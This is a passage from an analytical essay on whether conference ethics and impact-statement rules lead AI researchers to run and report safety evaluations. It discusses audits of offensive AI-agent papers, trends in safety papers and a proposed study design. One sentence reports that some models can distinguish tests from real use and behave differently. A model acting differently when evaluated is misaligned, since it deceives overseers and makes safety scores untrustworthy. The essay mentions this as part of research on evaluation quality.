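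Given the timing, the rule could have had some influence. NeurIPS announced the requirement in February 2020, and OpenAI posted the preprint on 28 May, shortly before the submission deadline, so the researchers had about three months to plan a section that would suit the conference. The preprint already had a section called "Broader Impacts", the phrase NeurIPS used.

But OpenAI had been doing this kind of work for at least a year. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and withheld the full model because it feared misuse. It released progressively larger versions until November and published reports on misuse and bias during that time. OpenAI therefore had the staff and a reason to test GPT-3 before NeurIPS introduced its requirement, and would very probably have run the tests without it.

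The requirement may still have helped get the results into the conference paper, since OpenAI could have left them in a separate report, as it had with GPT-2. It probably also helped that statements had no length limit in 2020. In 2021, a statement that long would have taken up most of the nine pages allowed unless the team moved it to an appendix. The case is decent evidence that a generous page allowance helps a willing team publish its tests, but weak evidence that a requirement makes teams run tests they don't want to run.

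### Recognising danger without reducing it

Research on AI agents that attack computer systems is a harder test of whether discussing danger leads to action, because misuse is clearly plausible there. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audits what such papers report about ethics. The 2026 revision covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, 35 from a database of published research and 19 found through citations of two early papers. Happe coded each paper on eleven points. Two language models then did the same, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements.

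| What the papers report | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment itself | 49 | 91% |
| Any statement about ethics | 37 | 69% |
| That others could misuse the work | 31 | 57% |
| A concrete mitigation | 8 | 15% |

A concrete mitigation could be reporting a vulnerability to the people who can fix it, restricting access for safety reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI agents. If general security advice also counts, the share rises to 33%. Nearly all the teams took care to prevent their own experiments from causing accidents, but few described anything that would protect the public from someone else using the result. Half the papers came with reusable code or prompts.

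The audit can cover only what researchers wrote down. In 43% of the papers, they did not say whether the code was available, and some may have withheld it as a precaution. Counting all of those papers, along with the general advice, would raise the share with a mitigation to 70%. That is surely too generous, but it shows how much the result depends on how one interprets missing information.

Of the 31 papers that recognised misuse, seven (23%) reported a concrete mitigation, compared with one of the other 23 (4%). This difference could be due to chance. When general advice is also counted, the figures are 52% and 9%, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers who discuss misuse therefore seem more likely to offer advice, but it is unclear whether they are more likely to carry out a concrete mitigation. Nor do these figures show that discussing misuse led to the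 advice, because careful researchers may do both.

All six security conferences in the audit reserved the right in 2026 to reject papers that ignored their ethics rules, but the rules varied. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required a titled ethics section, which only 37% of the audited papers had. Only USENIX required every paper to include mitigations or list the remaining risks. Two others gave authors only a sentence or two of guidance. None of the six required every paper to discuss dual use.

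Most of the 54 papers predate these rules, so they provide a baseline but can't show that the rules failed. Happe and Cito still expect a gap between recognizing harms and mitigating them, because authors can meet most of the requirements by documenting stakeholders and harms. They would prefer conferences to ask authors what concrete steps prevent harm and what harm they have accepted. NeurIPS could ask teams that release high-risk models the same questions without adding another form.

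The audit also shows that most of these papers report no mitigation, even though every one of them in a sense evaluates a dangerous capability. Their main results measure how well an AI system carries out attacks.

### More safety papers, but no count of safety tests

The share of papers mainly about AI safety at ten conferences rose from 0.5% (34 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (1,282 papers) in 2025. Silva (2026) measured this in *Whose Safety?* by using language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted over that period. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Papers on topics such as discrimination and privacy counted as ethics, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%.

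These figures don't show whether capability papers include more safety evaluation. Silva assigned each paper to one category from its title and abstract, so a paper on a faster language model would count as general machine learning even if its appendix had ten pages of misuse tests. Many of the 2,182 safety papers were not evaluations. The largest group (761) was about interpretability, meaning how models work inside. Another 422 were about red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, and only 11 were mainly evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

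The timing of the rise in safety papers doesn't suggest that impact statements caused it. The share of safety papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, long after NeurIPS had introduced and dropped its statement. ICML began requiring one in 2024, but it published only 18% of that year's papers in the sample, so its rule is unlikely to account for much of the rise.

Nobody appears to have counted safety evaluations in capability papers for any year through 2026. Nishi and colleagues list them among the changes some teams made after an ethics flag, but give no separate number. The share of capability papers that include safety evaluations has probably risen, because tests have become easier to run and more people care about the results, but this is a guess.

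### Other causes of a rise

Companies have their own reasons to test for safety. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities to look for in its models and what to do if it finds them. Companies often publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Their researchers can add some of the same results to a conference paper with little extra work.

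Regulation matters mostly to the same companies. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them using standardised protocols. One threshold is training that takes more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Few university teams train anything that large, so these laws can't directly explain more testing in academic papers. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, too late to affect more than a few of the papers in Silva's count.

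Public benchmarks are a more likely cause among academics. With HarmBench, for instance, researchers can measure how often a model complies with harmful requests without designing their own test, and reviewers who know the benchmark may ask for the score. Conferences deserve some credit for this, since NeurIPS created a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. They may well have done more for safety evaluation by publishing good tests than by asking authors to write about risk.

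Growing concern about AI, which may have prompted both the rules and some of the tests, makes these causes harder to separate.

More tests don't necessarily mean better evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues complain that developers publish a summary, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, but withhold the requests or the scoring method. They also cite research showing that one model often looks easier to attack than another because the two were measured differently. Some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, so a good score may be weak evidence of how a model will behave after release.

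### Frontier work outside conferences

In 2020 OpenAI submitted a paper on its most capable language model to NeurIPS. Companies now report safety tests of their strongest models largely in their own documents, where conference rules don't apply. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk report, and outsiders can't reproduce the safety results. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative kind of disclosure now available. Developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 on a 2025 transparency index.

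No one knows how much frontier research bypasses conferences, and the answer depends on what counts as frontier research. Companies still publish at conferences. In Ashurst and colleagues' data, 39% of the 2020 NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry. But the number of papers matters less than which systems they describe. If a few models pose most of the risk and their developers don't submit papers about them, even a strict and well-enforced conference rule wouldn't cover them. Conferences still have some indirect influence, because developers cite NeurIPS research in their system cards and use benchmarks and training methods from conference papers.

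Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require better evidence when authors claim that a frontier model is safe enough. Authors would list each such claim and publish what others need to check it, or share that material only with confidential reviewers if it is dangerous. A claim that nobody can check could stay in the paper as context, but authors could not use it to justify a release.

Unlike the safeguards question, this would be a rule about evaluations, but it would also cover any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, whatever the result. A team could avoid the extra work by leaving out the test or publishing elsewhere. The remaining tests would be more trustworthy, but there might be fewer of them.

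### A study that could isolate the effect

No study isolates the effect of an impact requirement on safety evaluation. A study could do this by comparing capability papers at ICML before and after 2024 with capability papers from the same years at a conference whose rules did not change. In an invented example, the share with a safety evaluation rises from 10% to 18% at ICML and from 10% to 13% at the other conference. Benchmarks, laws and public concern should affect both conferences about equally, so they would explain three points of ICML's rise, and the rule would probably explain the other five.

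The comparison needs a lot of papers because each of the four shares has its own sampling error, and the errors add up. Suppose the rule raised ICML's share from 10% to 15% and the other conference stayed at 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,250 papers in each of the four groups, or 5,000 in total. Comparing only ICML papers from before and after the rule would take about 680 in each group, but it couldn't separate the rule's effect from that of other changes over the same period.

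Silva's counts of accepted papers show whether this is feasible.

| Conference | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 1,233 | 1,828 | 2,610 | 3,330 |
| ICLR | 1,094 | 1,573 | 2,260 | 3,703 |
| NeurIPS | 2,671 | 3,218 | 4,034 | 5,286 |

If 2023 is the only "before" year, more than two-thirds of ICML's papers would have to be capability papers. Pooling 2022 with 2023, and 2024 with 2025, would lower the required share to 41% at ICML and 47% at ICLR, which seems achievable.

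NeurIPS has more papers but is a poor comparison for ICML, because it already asked authors about harm and added its Code of Ethics in 2023. ICLR may be better, though the researcher would first have to confirm that its ethics rules stayed the same. ICLR authors also submit in the autumn and ICML authors in the winter. Interest in safety is growing fast enough for those few months to matter, so the researcher should check that the two conferences showed similar trends in safety evaluation before 2024. ICML's 2023 guidelines already included a question about negative impacts, so the study would measure the effect of moving from a question to a compulsory statement, not the effect of having a rule.

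Coders would have to read whole papers, including appendices, and count only reported results. Ideally they would work from copies with the conference, year and impact statement removed, so that they couldn't guess which group a paper belonged to. They would also need a firm definition of a safety evaluation. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety research met Silva's narrower definition. To separate useful tests from those included for show, coders could record whether authors give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

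Coding errors would make the effect harder to detect. If coders missed a fifth of the real evaluations and wrongly found one in 2% of the other papers, a true rise of five percentage points would be measured as 3.9. The study would then need about 2,000 papers in each group. A language model could do most of the reading, with people checking a sample from each group.

Because the study would cover mostly accepted papers, even a clear rise in the share of capability papers with safety evaluations could mean either that authors ran more evaluations or that reviewers began to favour papers that had them. If the rule changed the habits of people who submit to both conferences, the comparison would understate its effect.

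The biggest obstacle to measuring the effect is that it may be small, since ICML authors can simply paste in the default statement. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of capability papers that include safety evaluation would take about 7,400 papers in each group, more than twice as many as ICML accepted in 2025. A study of 5,000 papers that found no effect would be good evidence against a large effect, but it couldn't rule out a small one.
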